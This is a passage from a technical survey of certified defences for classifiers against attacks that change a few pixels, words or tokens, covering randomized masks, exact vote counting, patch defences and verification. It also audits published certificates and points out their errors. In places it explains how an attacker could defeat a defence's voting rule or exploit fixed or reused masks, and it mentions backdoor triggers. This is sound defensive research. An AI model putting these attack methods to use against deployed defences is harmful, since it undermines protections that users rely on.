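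*RRISE* restores a guarantee, though a weaker one. After training the surrogate, it measures how much the predicted share exceeds a sampled lower bound on each input in a separate calibration set. It then picks an offset δ large enough to cover most of these errors and subtracts it from every later prediction. For a new input drawn from the same source, the corrected share is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β accounts for sampling error during calibration and γ for inputs whose error exceeds the offset.

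On four image collections, the surrogate's proportion of images certified with the right label was within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies. But the main comparison allowed both methods a failure probability of 0.25, five times Levine and Feizi's value. Including preparation, the surrogate takes less computation than full sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. On CIFAR-10, it takes about 200,000 inputs before it uses less computation than the two adaptive sampling methods in the same tests.

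The failure probability also means something different for a calibrated surrogate. When we sample masks, the failure probability is at most α for each input, because the randomness comes from the masks. For a calibrated surrogate, the randomness comes largely from which input arrives, so the surrogate may be wrong every time on a particular kind of input. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that an attacker finds by searching for ones the surrogate scores too high, because they aren't drawn from the same source as the calibration data.

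The same calibration would work for masks, using vote shares from masked copies as training targets and subtracting Δ(r) at the end. Since the thresholds for digits are 0.03 to 0.06 apart, an offset of 0.05 would typically reduce the certified radius by one or two pixels.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a simple test. The system chooses the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, runs the model on one more copy, and approves the prediction if the score for that label exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, it runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs. The cutoff has to be high enough that the test rarely approves inputs that fail the full certificate, since only those can be approved wrongly.

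In expectation, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their label. Unlike the guarantee in *RRISE*, this one covers attacked inputs, provided that their clean originals come from the same source as the calibration set. But it is an average over inputs, so there is no guarantee for an individual input or a rare class.

On ImageNet with a ResNet and a radius of 0.14, the test needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000 and approved 56.1% of predictions, compared with 70.1% for full sampling. The gap was wider at larger radii. At 0.5, the test approved 29.0%, compared with 54.7%. Running the full certificate whenever the test refused approval raised the proportion at radius 0.14 to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The excess over 70.1% consists of approvals that the full certificate would not support. On news articles classified by the language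 model RoBERTa, with an attacker who inserts words, the test approved 70.7% of predictions for one insertion and 10.3% for four, compared with 89.3% and 38.8% for full sampling.

Masks work poorly with this method. To allow for attacks, the form of calibration that needs less computation lowers the target of 5% to the smallest value from which an attack could raise the error rate to 5%. With masks, an attack can raise any probability by Δ(r), so the target becomes 0.05 − Δ(r). For digits with 45 kept pixels, Δ(1) is already 0.057, so the target is negative. For ImageNet with 1,000 kept pixels, the target stays positive for up to two changed pixels, although sampling can certify as many as 34. The form that needs more computation, which runs many copies of each calibration input, would lose less because it adds Δ(r) only for inputs that lack a full certificate.

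### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Laplace-bridged smoothing tries to calculate the effect of the noise instead of sampling the noise. It runs the network once on the clean image and measures how the network's internal features respond to very small changes. It treats that response as linear to work out how Gaussian noise would spread the label scores, then converts the result into a distribution over label probabilities. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes almost no compute, and counts how often each label comes first. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, certification took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

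The paper's own results count against its presentation of the outcome as a formal certificate. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling found a certifiable majority for the right label on 8.4% of images, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4%. If both procedures refer to the same smoothed classifier, most of the additional certificates must be wrong, since 100,000 samples would rarely miss a clear majority. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the last step accounts for the randomness of draws from the approximate distribution, but not for the error of the approximation.

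With masks, the approximation would be even worse, because hiding most of the input is a large change. In the ten-word text, the score min(1, z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4) equals 1 on the full text and stays at 1 when a little of any one word is hidden. A straight-line approximation around the full text therefore predicts A for every mask. With masks that keep two words, it would certify the label against two changed words, although only 30 of the 45 masks actually give A and replacing one word can change the label.

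### Quantum amplitude estimation

The quantum algorithm of Wollschläger and colleagues in theory needs quadratically fewer calls than sampling. It rotates the superposition of altered inputs by an angle 2θ, where sin²θ is the vote share, then estimates the angle with a standard procedure called phase estimation. As with sampling, the result is a bound on the vote share that has a small probability of being wrong.

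So far the evidence comes from simulations on ordinary computers, with inputs small enough for an exact count. One test used digits in which only 17 pixels could change, another used graphs with six nodes, and a third used film reviews with eight to ten removable words. The researchers precomputed the classifier's answers instead of running it as a quantum circuit. In the digit test, the error fell almost as fast as the theory predicts, but at the sizes tested it was still larger than the error of ordinary sampling.

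Because of its constant factors, the quantum method needs more calls than ordinary sampling at moderate precision. It repeats the phase estimation about 17 · ln(1/α) times, or 51 times for α = 0.05. With seven qubits to record the angle, each repetition takes 127 calls, for a total of about 6,500. For a share near 0.9, the error is then about 0.015, which ordinary sampling achieves with about a thousand masks. The quantum method would be worth using only when much higher precision is needed, such as for a share within 0.001 of a threshold.

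Fixed-weight masks would need a different starting superposition. Wollschläger and colleagues flip each bit independently, which takes a separate rotation of each qubit. Masks of weight k need an equal superposition of all strings with exactly k ones (a Dicke state), and efficient circuits for preparing it exist. The harder requirement is a quantum computer that can run the base classifier on a superposition of inputs.

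## Ways to avoid sampling

With an exact vote share, the certificate has no failure probability, and the classifier can label every input without a statistical test. Computing the exact share requires either few enough masks to run the base classifier on all of them or a base classifier simple enough that its votes can be counted without running it. For images and neural networks, the defender can still compute an exact vote by using a much smaller set of masks, but this produces a different smoothed classifier, often with a lower limit on its certified radius.

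### Running every mask

Plain enumeration is cheaper than sampling whenever C(d,k) is below the planned number of samples. If a text has 20 words and each mask keeps four, there are 4,845 masks. Someone who planned to draw 10,000 would save half of the runs and get the exact share. The table gives the longest input for which this works:

| Features kept | At most 10,000 masks | At most 100,000 masks |
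|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 features | 447 features |
| 3 | 40 | 85 |
| 4 | 23 | 40 |
| 5 | 18 | 28 |

Enumeration can also stop early. In the 20-word text, 1,785 of the 4,845 masks include at least one of any two changed words, so label A is safe against two changes once it has 4,208 votes. No vote can certify three changes, because just over half of the masks include at least one of the three words. A sequential test may still need fewer runs than enumeration when one label leads by a wide margin.

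A full list of votes shows A's share and also how many of A's votes come from masks that keep each word. This gives the exact β in Zeng and colleagues' refinement without further runs. For two changed words out of 20, there are only 190 pairs to check.

### Counting the votes of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. For a fixed input, the result of each test depends only on whether the mask keeps the feature. The masked copy follows the branch for the feature's value if the feature is kept, and the branch for NULL if it is hidden. If these are the same branch, the test does not restrict the mask.

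The path to a leaf therefore requires certain features to be kept and certain others to be hidden. If it requires a kept features and b hidden ones, the mask still has to choose k − a features from the d − a − b that the path leaves free. The leaf collects

C(d − a − b, k − a)

masks. Adding up the leaves with label A gives A's exact number of votes.

The rule for the ten-word text can be written as a tree that asks whether word 1 is visible, then word 2, and so on to word 4. It answers A at the first yes, and B after four noes:

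| Leaf | a | b | Masks | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 kept | 1 | 0 | C(9,1) = 9 | A |
| Word 1 hidden, word 2 kept | 1 | 1 | C(8,1) = 8 | A |
| Words 1–2 hidden, word 3 kept | 1 | 2 | C(7,1) = 7 | A |
| Words 1–3 hidden, word 4 kept | 1 | 3 | C(6,1) = 6 | A |
| Words 1–4 hidden | 0 | 4 | C(6,2) = 15 | B |

A gets 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30 votes and B gets 15, as before. Every mask reaches exactly one leaf, so the counts must add up to 45, which is a useful check on a program. For a 784-pixel digit, a tree with a thousand leaves requires computing a thousand binomial coefficients instead of doing 4 × 10^73 runs.

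This doesn't extend to large collections of trees. If the label depends on the sum of many trees' outputs, the calculation has to track which leaf a mask reaches in every tree, and each added tree multiplies the number of possible combinations. Even trees with only two tests each are enough to build the clique counter from the discussion of #P-hardness, using one tree for each pair of points not joined by an edge.

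### Counting the votes of a linear rule

A linear rule gives each visible feature a score, adds the scores and votes A if the total reaches a threshold. When the scores are small whole numbers, many masks share the same total, and dynamic programming can count them together. Let w_i be the score of feature i on this input, with hidden features scoring zero. Let N_i(j,s) be the number of ways to choose j of the first i features so that their scores add up to s. Feature i is either left out or included, so

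N_i(j,s) = N_{i−1}(j,s) + N_{i−1}(j − 1, s − w_i)

The table starts with N_0(0,0) = 1 and zeros elsewhere. After the last feature, A's votes are the sum of N_d(k,s) over all totals s that reach the threshold.

The ten-word rule also has this form, with a score of 1 for words 1 to 4, 0 for the rest and a threshold of 1. After four words, the table has one way to choose no words, four ways to choose one word with total 1 and six ways to choose two words with total 2. After all ten words, 15 of the masks that keep two words have total 0, 24 have total 1 and 6 have total 2.

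For a digit with 45 kept pixels and whole-number scores between −10 and 10, there are 901 possible totals, and filling the table takes about 32 million additions. If the scores have many decimal places, nearly every mask may have a different total, which makes the table too large. The remedy is to round the scores first and deploy the rounded rule, so that the certificate applies to the deployed classifier.

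### Decision stumps and nearest neighbours

The published exact methods use noise other than fixed-weight masks. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, by Horváth, Müller and colleagues, gives a method for ensembles of stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. The method combines all stumps that test the same feature into one function of that feature. If the noise on each feature is independent, the outputs of these functions are also independent, and dynamic programming gives the exact distribution of their sum. To keep the dynamic programming table small, the method rounds each stump's output to a grid, typically of 100 values.

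The method took 1.2 seconds in total to certify about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 with more than 500 stumps. It certified the right label for 94.1% of these images against changes with a total absolute size of 1.0, compared with 66.5% for an earlier method for tree-based models.

Horváth and colleagues add Gaussian or uniform noise to the features, so these figures are not evidence about masks. Fixed-weight masks also break the independence that the calculation needs, since keeping one feature makes it less likely that the mask keeps another. Adding the index j from the table above, which records how many features the mask has kept so far, would account for this dependence and let the same dynamic programme count a stump ensemble's votes over fixed-weight masks exactly.

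Horváth and colleagues add no noise to categorical features, such as colour or occupation. They calculate how far changing each feature could move the ensemble's output, then add up the r largest effects to bound the effect of changing any r features. This works because the output is a sum with one term per feature. A defender whose model is a linear rule or a stump ensemble can certify robustness to changes in a few features this way and may not need a vote over masks.

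*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact algorithm for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples. The method adds Gaussian or uniform noise to the training examples to protect against backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in the training data. Other models have to be trained many times on noisy copies of the data, but for nearest neighbours the algorithm computes the result directly in polynomial time. The guarantee covers planted changes up to a certain total size, not up to a certain number of changed features.

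With masks, the simplest nearest-neighbour classifier reduces to a linear rule. Suppose there is one stored text for A and one for B, and the classifier picks the one that agrees with more of the visible words. Let u be the number of positions where only the A text agrees with the input, and v the number where only the B text does. The masks that vote A number

Σ C(u,i) · C(v,j) · C(d − u − v, k − i − j)

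where the sum runs over all i greater than j. With many stored texts, the count has to keep track of many comparisons at once, and the table soon becomes too large.

### A few well-spread masks

A certificate doesn't need all C(d,k) masks. It needs a limit on how many masks an attacker can reach. Take any fixed list of masks in which each feature appears in at most a fraction q of them. Then r changed features appear in at most a fraction rq, so no vote share can move by more than rq. Label A is safe if

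p_A − rq > 1/2, or p_A − p_B > 2rq

The base classifier runs once on each mask in the list, so each class's share of the votes is exact. The list must not depend on the feature values; otherwise an attacker could change the list as well as the votes.

In the ten-word text, five masks are enough if each word appears in exactly one of them. Suppose the masks keep words 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8, and 9 and 10, and the base classifier votes A on the first four and B on the last. Replacing one word can change at most one vote, so A still wins by at least three to two. Five runs therefore certify the prediction against a one-word replacement that the vote over all 45 masks cannot withstand.

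The result depends on a lucky choice of pairs. If the masks keep words 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, B wins three votes to two. Among all ways to divide the ten words into pairs, 38% give A four votes and a certificate, 57% give A three votes and no certificate, and 5% make B the winner. A's average share of the votes is 2/3, the same as over all 45 masks. A small list replaces sampling error with dependence on which masks are chosen. The defender can measure this dependence on validation data before fixing the list.

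### Seventeen blocks of pixels

The 784 pixels of a handwritten-digit image divide into 17 disjoint blocks of 46 or 47 pixels, close to the 45 that Levine and Feizi's masks keep. Each changed pixel affects only one block's vote. If all 17 votes agree, the predicted class still wins after eight pixels change, because it keeps at least nine votes, but it can lose after nine pixels change. The vote over all masks of weight 45 can survive eleven changed pixels.

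| Changed pixels | Votes needed from 17 blocks | As a share | Share needed over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.765 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 17 | 1 | 0.878 |
| 9 | impossible | – | 0.914 |
| 11 | impossible | – | 0.980 |

The full set of masks certifies more changes than disjoint blocks do because some masks keep several changed pixels at once. Each pixel appears in 5.7% of the masks of weight 45, so nine changed pixels would reach 52% of the masks if no mask kept two of them. Many masks do, and the nine pixels reach only 41%. An attacker can't avoid this overlap by choosing other pixels. With 17 disjoint blocks, the attacker can avoid it by picking one pixel from each of nine blocks. In general, disjoint blocks certify fewer than 0.5 · d/k changes, and the full set of masks certifies about 0.69 · d/k.

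The blocks mainly remove the failure probability. They save less computation than it seems, because at α = 0.05 sampling needs only 24 unanimous masks to certify eight pixels, not counting the first batch that picks the label.

A larger fixed list gives finer vote shares but doesn't necessarily raise the number of pixel changes that can be certified. Suppose the defender draws 10,000 masks of weight 45 once and uses them for every image. The most frequent pixel would typically appear in about 6.5% of them, so the simple bound rq would certify at most seven changes. The true limit may be higher, but finding it requires searching for the set of pixels that overlaps the most masks.

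### A separate model for each group of features

In *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) present feature partition aggregation, which divides the features among T disjoint groups and trains a separate model on each, so no single network has to handle every possible mask. Each model always receives the same features, so hidden pixels can be set to zero without a special NULL symbol. If class A leads by G votes after ties are counted against it, the certified radius is G/2 rounded down.

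Using separate models extends the guarantee to training data, because a feature that an attacker changes in every training example still affects only the one model that uses it. Randomized ablation lacks this guarantee because its single base classifier is trained on all features. The guarantee could matter for a network of sensors in which an attacker controls one sensor throughout.

Plain voting wastes the votes for labels that finish third or lower. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also use a run-off between the two leading labels, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In their example with four models, label 0 has two votes and labels 1 and 2 have one each, so plain voting certifies no changes. Three of the four models score label 0 above label 1, and the run-off certifies one change.

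The comparison with randomized ablation uses Jia and colleagues' improved certificate, with the number of kept features tuned for each method. Weather is a table of weather measurements, and Ames is a table of house sales. For these datasets, certification means that the predicted temperature or price stays within a set margin.

| Data | Median radius, partition | Median radius, ablation | Speed-up |
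|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 | 743 times |
| MNIST | 12 | 10 | 235 times |
| Weather | 4 | 1 | 3,134 times |
| Ames | 3 | 1 | 1,082 times |

The median radius of 12 pixels on MNIST comes from 60 models, each given about 13 pixels, and this setup is less accurate than ablation (87.2% compared with 93.1%). When both methods have a median radius of ten pixels, the partition is more accurate, with 96.1% compared with 93.1% on MNIST and 75.0% compared with 64.7% on CIFAR-10. So although disjoint groups have a lower maximum radius for a given number of visible pixels, specialized models can classify accurately from fewer pixels, which more than compensates.

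The speed-ups are relative to sampling 100,000 masks per input. A few hundred masks often suffice, so a well-chosen sampling procedure would remove much of the advantage. But training the 60 models for MNIST or the 115 for CIFAR-10 on a single machine took about ten times as long as training one ablation model. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet.

The choice of groups matters here, as it does for the ten words. Giving every T-th pixel to the same model spreads each group over the whole image. Compared with random groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Overlapping groups sometimes did slightly better than random disjoint ones, but often did worse than regularly spaced ones. Overlap also makes the exact radius NP-hard to compute, because one feature can affect several models and finding the attacker's best choice becomes a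 search problem.

### Turning a wheel of masks

The same counting appears in work on explanations, which are often sets of features that supposedly determined a prediction. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call an explanation stable if showing the model more features leaves its answer unchanged. They average the model's label scores over masks that keep each feature with probability λ. Showing one more feature can then move a score by at most λ, so if the top label leads the runner-up by p_A − p_B, the explanation is stable for up to (p_A − p_B)/(2λ) added features.

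The proof uses only the probability that a mask keeps each individual feature. It doesn't require the mask to choose features independently, so Xue and colleagues can use masks that are easy to enumerate. They assign each feature a position from 1 to n. The first mask keeps the features at the first λn positions, and each later mask moves this window one position along, wrapping from n back to 1. This gives n masks, and exactly λn of them keep each feature.

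Suppose ten words are assigned to five positions. A window of one position gives five disjoint groups, and a window of two positions gives five overlapping masks in which every word appears twice. In both cases, five runs give the exact average. If an independent coin flip decided whether to keep each word, the exact average would require running all 1,024 masks.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, which shares two authors with that work, argues that these guarantees are too conservative and returns to sampling to estimate how often the answer stays the same when up to r random features are added. If 299 random additions all leave the answer unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all such additions would change it. This helps judge an explanation, but it can't replace a certificate against an attacker, who would look for the additions that change the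 answer.

### Blocks and bands against patches

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this fact by choosing masks that keep neighbouring pixels, either one square block or one vertical band of the image, wrapping around at the edges. A band of width s has only as many positions as the image has columns, and a patch of m × m pixels overlaps the band in m + s − 1 of those positions.

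On CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 columns, a 5 × 5 patch appears in eight of the 32 masks when the bands are four pixels wide. Each mask keeps 128 pixels. If those 128 pixels were scattered instead, 97% of the masks would show some part of the patch. Scattered masks can certify robustness to 25 changed pixels only if they keep at most 27 of the 1,024 pixels, which gives the base classifier very little information.

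| Data and patch | Bands: certified | Bands: accuracy | Scattered pixels: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 57.6% | 83.8% | 13.3% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 52.4% | 96.5% | 7.6% |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | 13.9% | 44.6% | not tested |

The figure of 13.3% could have been higher, because Levine and Feizi tried no mask weight below 25 on CIFAR-10. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned the weight, the original certificate reached 28.2% and Jia and colleagues' version reached 36.4%. Bands still do much better on square patches.

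Levine and Feizi's method avoids sampling by giving up guarantees against attacks of some shapes. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on CIFAR-10 against all rectangles of 24 pixels, and its certified accuracy ranged from 72.7% down to zero, depending on the shape. A strip one pixel high and 24 wide touches 27 of the 32 bands of width four, which is too many for any vote to certify a prediction. Feature partition aggregation certified 41.6% for any 24 pixels, even scattered ones.

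To measure the value of an exact vote, Levine and Feizi also ran the band method with 10,000 random draws. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.4% to 50.4%. The sampled version also used the majority condition, while the exact version compared A with the runner-up, and most of the drop must come from that change. Sampling error can hardly explain it, because one vote in 32 is a step of 0.031, several times the error of 10,000 draws, so the sample almost always identifies the exact count.

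Exact counts also let the base classifier abstain safely. Many bands of a digit image are entirely black, and a forced vote on them is arbitrary. Allowing abstention raised certified accuracy on the MNIST validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%, but had little effect on CIFAR-10, where every band contains some information.

### Masks that hide the patch

Other patch defences hide one region and keep the rest of the image, so the network loses little accuracy. But most masks then leave at least part of the patch visible, so a majority vote cannot guarantee the right label. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, solves this with pairs of masks. If the network gives the right label whichever two regions are hidden, then on the attacked image the mask that covers the patch gives the right label whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser can then detect any mask that gives a wrong label, because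 adding a second mask that covers the patch changes the label. With n masks, this can take on the order of n² runs.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pairs with one round of masks, arranged so that several of them cover the patch wherever it is. Along one direction, a mask of length M completely covers a patch of length L if the centre of the patch lies in the mask's middle M − L positions. Placing the masks so that these middle parts lie side by side covers every position once, and adding shifted copies of the grid covers each position several times. For a 32 × 32 pixel patch on an ImageNet photograph, with 48 × 48 pixel masks and sixfold coverage, this gives 42 · 28 = 1,176 masks.

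With a vision transformer, *CertMask* reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But its theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the voting rule returns the right label. If the predictions disagree, the rule returns the label that occurs exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none.

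An attacker can defeat this rule. Six of the 1,176 copies hide the patch and give the right label, but the attacker may control the other 1,170. If one of those also gives the right label and the other 1,169 all give the same wrong label, the right label has seven votes. The rule for six votes then doesn't apply, so the majority vote returns the wrong label. The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower bound on accuracy under attack, and a certificate based on Lyu and colleagues' coverage result would need a different voting rule.

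### Verifying the network directly

One can also prove, without a vote, that an ordinary network keeps its label under any change to a few pixels, but this requires the network's weights. The usual tools bound each unit of the network from above and below by linear functions of the input. For a linear function, one can easily find the worst change to t pixels by computing the most that each pixel can lower the value and adding up the t largest amounts. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, prove that this method gives the exact minimum of the linear function, for colour images too.

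The linear functions only approximate the network, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the method alone verified none of the 61 images known to be robust to one changed pixel. Verifiers therefore split the problem. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, choose sets of more than t pixels so that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one set. They try to prove each set safe, and split it into smaller sets if they can't. Combining this with the tighter bounds made the hardest cases 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, though the time limit was still five hours per image.

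*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem more flexibly, by also considering attacks in which only some of the changed pixels lie in a chosen set. At five pixels, it verified 641 of the 740 cases with no already known attack within half an hour each, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. The success rate was 99.8% at three pixels and about 57% at six.

These proofs have no failure probability, and the deployed network runs only once per image, with its normal accuracy. Sampling over masks works on ImageNet, but these proofs were tested only on networks with 384 to about 35,000 units, and the only CIFAR-10 test covered ten images and three changed pixels.

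A verifier also can't make a fragile network robust. One network that Deng and colleagues tested classified 94 of 100 handwritten digits correctly. For 32 of these, a search had already found an attack that changed at most six pixels. The verifier proved 55 of the others safe and left seven undecided. Levine and Feizi's vote over masks certified half of all test digits against changes to eight pixels.

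## Checking a certificate for errors

A reader can find many errors in a published certificate without running a model. The formulas are short enough to try on a text of three or ten words, and a certified radius above the upper limit must be wrong because no vote could support it. Other errors are in the code, the statistics or the description of the attacker.

### A condition that is too weak by exactly one

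Cheng and colleagues certify language-model prompts by sampling masks. Let P0 be the chance that a mask hides every changed token, so that Δ(r) = 1 − P0. Their proof ends with the correct runner-up condition, p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P0). But in the version of February 2026, the theorem and the algorithm use a different one:

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2·P0

The right-hand side of the stated condition is 1 lower than in the proof. With two labels, the lead p_A − p_B equals 2p_A − 1, so the stated condition reduces to p_A > Δ(r). Meeting this condition guarantees that A keeps some votes after the attack, but not a majority.

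A three-token input is enough for a test. If each mask keeps one token, there are three masks. Suppose all three vote A and the attacker changes two tokens. P0 is then 1/3, the stated threshold is also 1/3, and A's lead of 1 passes. Yet the attacker controls two of the three votes, so B can win by two to one. The proved threshold is 4/3, which no lead can reach. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe this kind of base classifier, a "Trojan" that answers normally until it sees a trigger token.

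Setting r = 0 is an even quicker test. When nothing changes, P0 is 1 and any lead should be enough, so the threshold should be 0, but the stated formula gives −1. When the masks keep every token, P0 is 0 and the threshold should be impossible to exceed. Cheng and colleagues checked this second case, where the wrong formula correctly gives 1.

The stated condition certifies A against three changed words in the ten-word text, because A has 30 votes and three changed words produce 24 hits. But changing one word can flip the label, so the certificate is wrong.

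Before relying on this criticism, a reader should look for a corrected version of the paper. Correcting the theorem alone would not rescue the results, however. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.99993. The table compares their median radii with the largest radius that each condition could certify from such a vote, for prompts of any length:

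| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Maximum, proved condition | Maximum, stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 90 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 26 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 4 |

None of these medians can follow from the proved condition. The medians at 50% and 70% are too large even for the stated condition, so the code or the reporting must contain another error. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens and also report an average radius of 14.6 at that setting. Under the stated condition, a radius of 15 would require about 480 million unanimous samples.

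The paper's text also doesn't match its tables. The text gives the baseline's certified accuracy against one changed token as 37.8%, but the table lists 72.1% for one changed token and 37.8% for three. The drop in one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% was measured in an experiment, so it doesn't depend on the theorem.

### An average used as a worst case

The refinement by Zeng and colleagues, which replaces Δ(r) with β·Δ(r), is valid only with the largest β over all the sets of words that an attacker might change. In their experiments, they instead set β, the proportion of hits that vote A on the clean text, equal to p_A. The majority condition then becomes, apart from sampling error,

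p_A · (1 − Δ(r)) > 1/2

With one word changed in the ten-word text, the left-hand side is 2/3 · 0.8 = 0.533, so the condition certifies A. But the attack on word 1 described earlier makes A lose, because the true β for word 1 is 1, not 2/3.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for approximating β by p_A. First, as the number of changed words grows, nearly every mask keeps at least one of them, so the hits include nearly all masks and β approaches p_A. Second, they compared the distributions of β and p_A over the test texts. For each text, they drew 200 random sets of changed words, estimated β for each set from up to 10,000 masks and averaged the estimates. When enough words changed, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) below 2.5 × 10^−5.

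That measurement had to come out as it did because every mask keeps the same number of words. Each mask is therefore equally likely to keep at least one word from a random set of changed words of a given size, so the average of β over all such sets is exactly p_A for any classifier. In the ten-word text, β is 1 for each of words 1 to 4 and 4/9 for each of the other six, and the average is (4 + 6 · 4/9)/10 = 2/3. But an attacker doesn't choose words at random. Zeng and colleagues observe that the sentiment of a text often depends on a few specific words, and in those texts the worst β is furthest above the average.

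The first reason is correct in the limit, but that limit doesn't apply to certificates. A certificate requires Δ(r) to be below 1/2, so more than half of the masks must still be misses.

The error is easy to overlook because it vanishes when the vote is unanimous. β is then 1, and both conditions give the same ceiling. The error matters when the vote is further from unanimous. For eight changed pixels in a digit with 45 kept pixels, the approximation lowers the required vote share from 0.878 to 0.804.

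*MaskPure*, which uses a language model to fill in the hidden words before classifying, adopts both the theorem and the approximation, citing Zeng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues use the approximation for search ranking and support it with a similar experiment on 100 examples, each with 500 random sets of changed words. Their attacker has the opposite goal, which is to raise a document's score. Their β is the average score of the attacked document. The defender has never seen that document, and their algorithm estimates β from the clean one.

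The ten-word text also shows this if B's vote share is used as the score. B's share starts at 1/3, so even without the unjustified factor 1/C(T,k) in the printed bound, the estimate limits its rise to 1/3 · 0.2 = 0.067. Replacing word 1 raises it by 0.2, three times as much. Even the attacked text's own average, 24/45, would give a limit of only 0.107. An attacker may be able to give every hit the highest possible score, so a safe bound has to drop the extra factor and set β to 1, which leaves Δ(r).

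A defender can still use Zeng and colleagues' theorem correctly when only one word is changed. The product β·Δ(1) is the share of all masks that keep the changed word and vote A. The defender samples masks to get an upper confidence bound on this share for each word, then uses the largest bound in place of Δ(1). To keep the total failure probability at α, the defender must divide α among the bounds for all the words and the bound on p_A.

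### A radius that is one too large

Zeng and colleagues' printed algorithm increases the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that number, which is one more than the certified radius. A test with a unanimous vote and masks that keep at least half of the features can reveal this error. The program should return 0, but it returns 1 if it has the error.

Some published radii are one above the ceiling. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 on film-review sentences when the masks hide only 20% of the words, although the ceiling there is 0. Their radii for news articles are also one above the ceiling when the masks hide 40% to 75% of the words. In the table of *MaskPure*, every radius is one above the ceiling: 1 when the masks hide 10% to 50% of the words, and 2 when they hide 60% or 70%. An off-by-one error would explain all these entries. It may also have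 added one to Zeng and colleagues' largest radius, five words when the masks hide 90% or 95%, but the ceiling there is too high to reveal it.

### Hidden features that leak

The proof assumes that the clean and attacked inputs produce identical copies whenever the mask hides all the changes. Code can break this assumption even when the formulas are correct. For example, a program might adjust an image to a standard average brightness before applying the mask. A single changed pixel then changes the average and therefore every pixel the mask keeps, so the attacker can influence all the votes.

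The test is to take two inputs that differ in a few features, apply a mask that hides all the differing features, and compare what the model receives. The results must be identical bit for bit. For text, the comparison should come after tokenization, because a misspelled word can split into more tokens than the original and shift the position of every token after it.

### A fixed set of masks

A certificate computed from sampled masks applies to the vote over all C(d,k) masks. If a system samples masks once and reuses them for every prediction, it runs a different classifier, and Δ(r) no longer bounds how much an attacker can change its vote shares.

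Suppose five masks on a ten-word text keep words 1 and 5, 1 and 6, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, and the classifier predicts A under all five. On average a word appears in one of the five masks, which matches Δ(1) = 0.2, but word 1 appears in three. Replacing word 1 can change those three predictions to B, giving B a majority of three to two.

The problem remains with more masks. When each mask keeps 45 pixels of a digit, 100 random masks that all give the same prediction certify it against ten changed pixels at α = 0.05. If the system keeps using those 100 masks and publishes them, an attacker can look for the pixels that appear in the most masks. A pixel appears in about six masks on average, but the most frequent one typically appears in 14. An attacker who picks each further pixel to reach as many new masks as possible typically needs only five pixels to reach more than half of them.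 The ten-pixel certificate is still correct for the ideal classifier, but the deployed classifier may fail when five pixels change.

The check for a fixed set of masks counts how many masks keep each feature and adds up the r largest counts. With two labels, the prediction A is safe if A's votes minus this sum are still more than half of the total. In the example with five masks, this leaves 5 − 3 = 2 votes, which is too few. The same rule applies to deliberately designed mask sets, which spread the features evenly to keep the largest count low.

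A program can also fix its masks by accident. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) explains that the usual random number generators compute their output from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. A line of code that resets the seed at the start of each prediction therefore gives every input the same masks. Researchers often set a seed so that others can reproduce their experiments, which is harmless if they set it once at the start of a run and no attacker knows it.

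### Faulty and sabotaged random numbers

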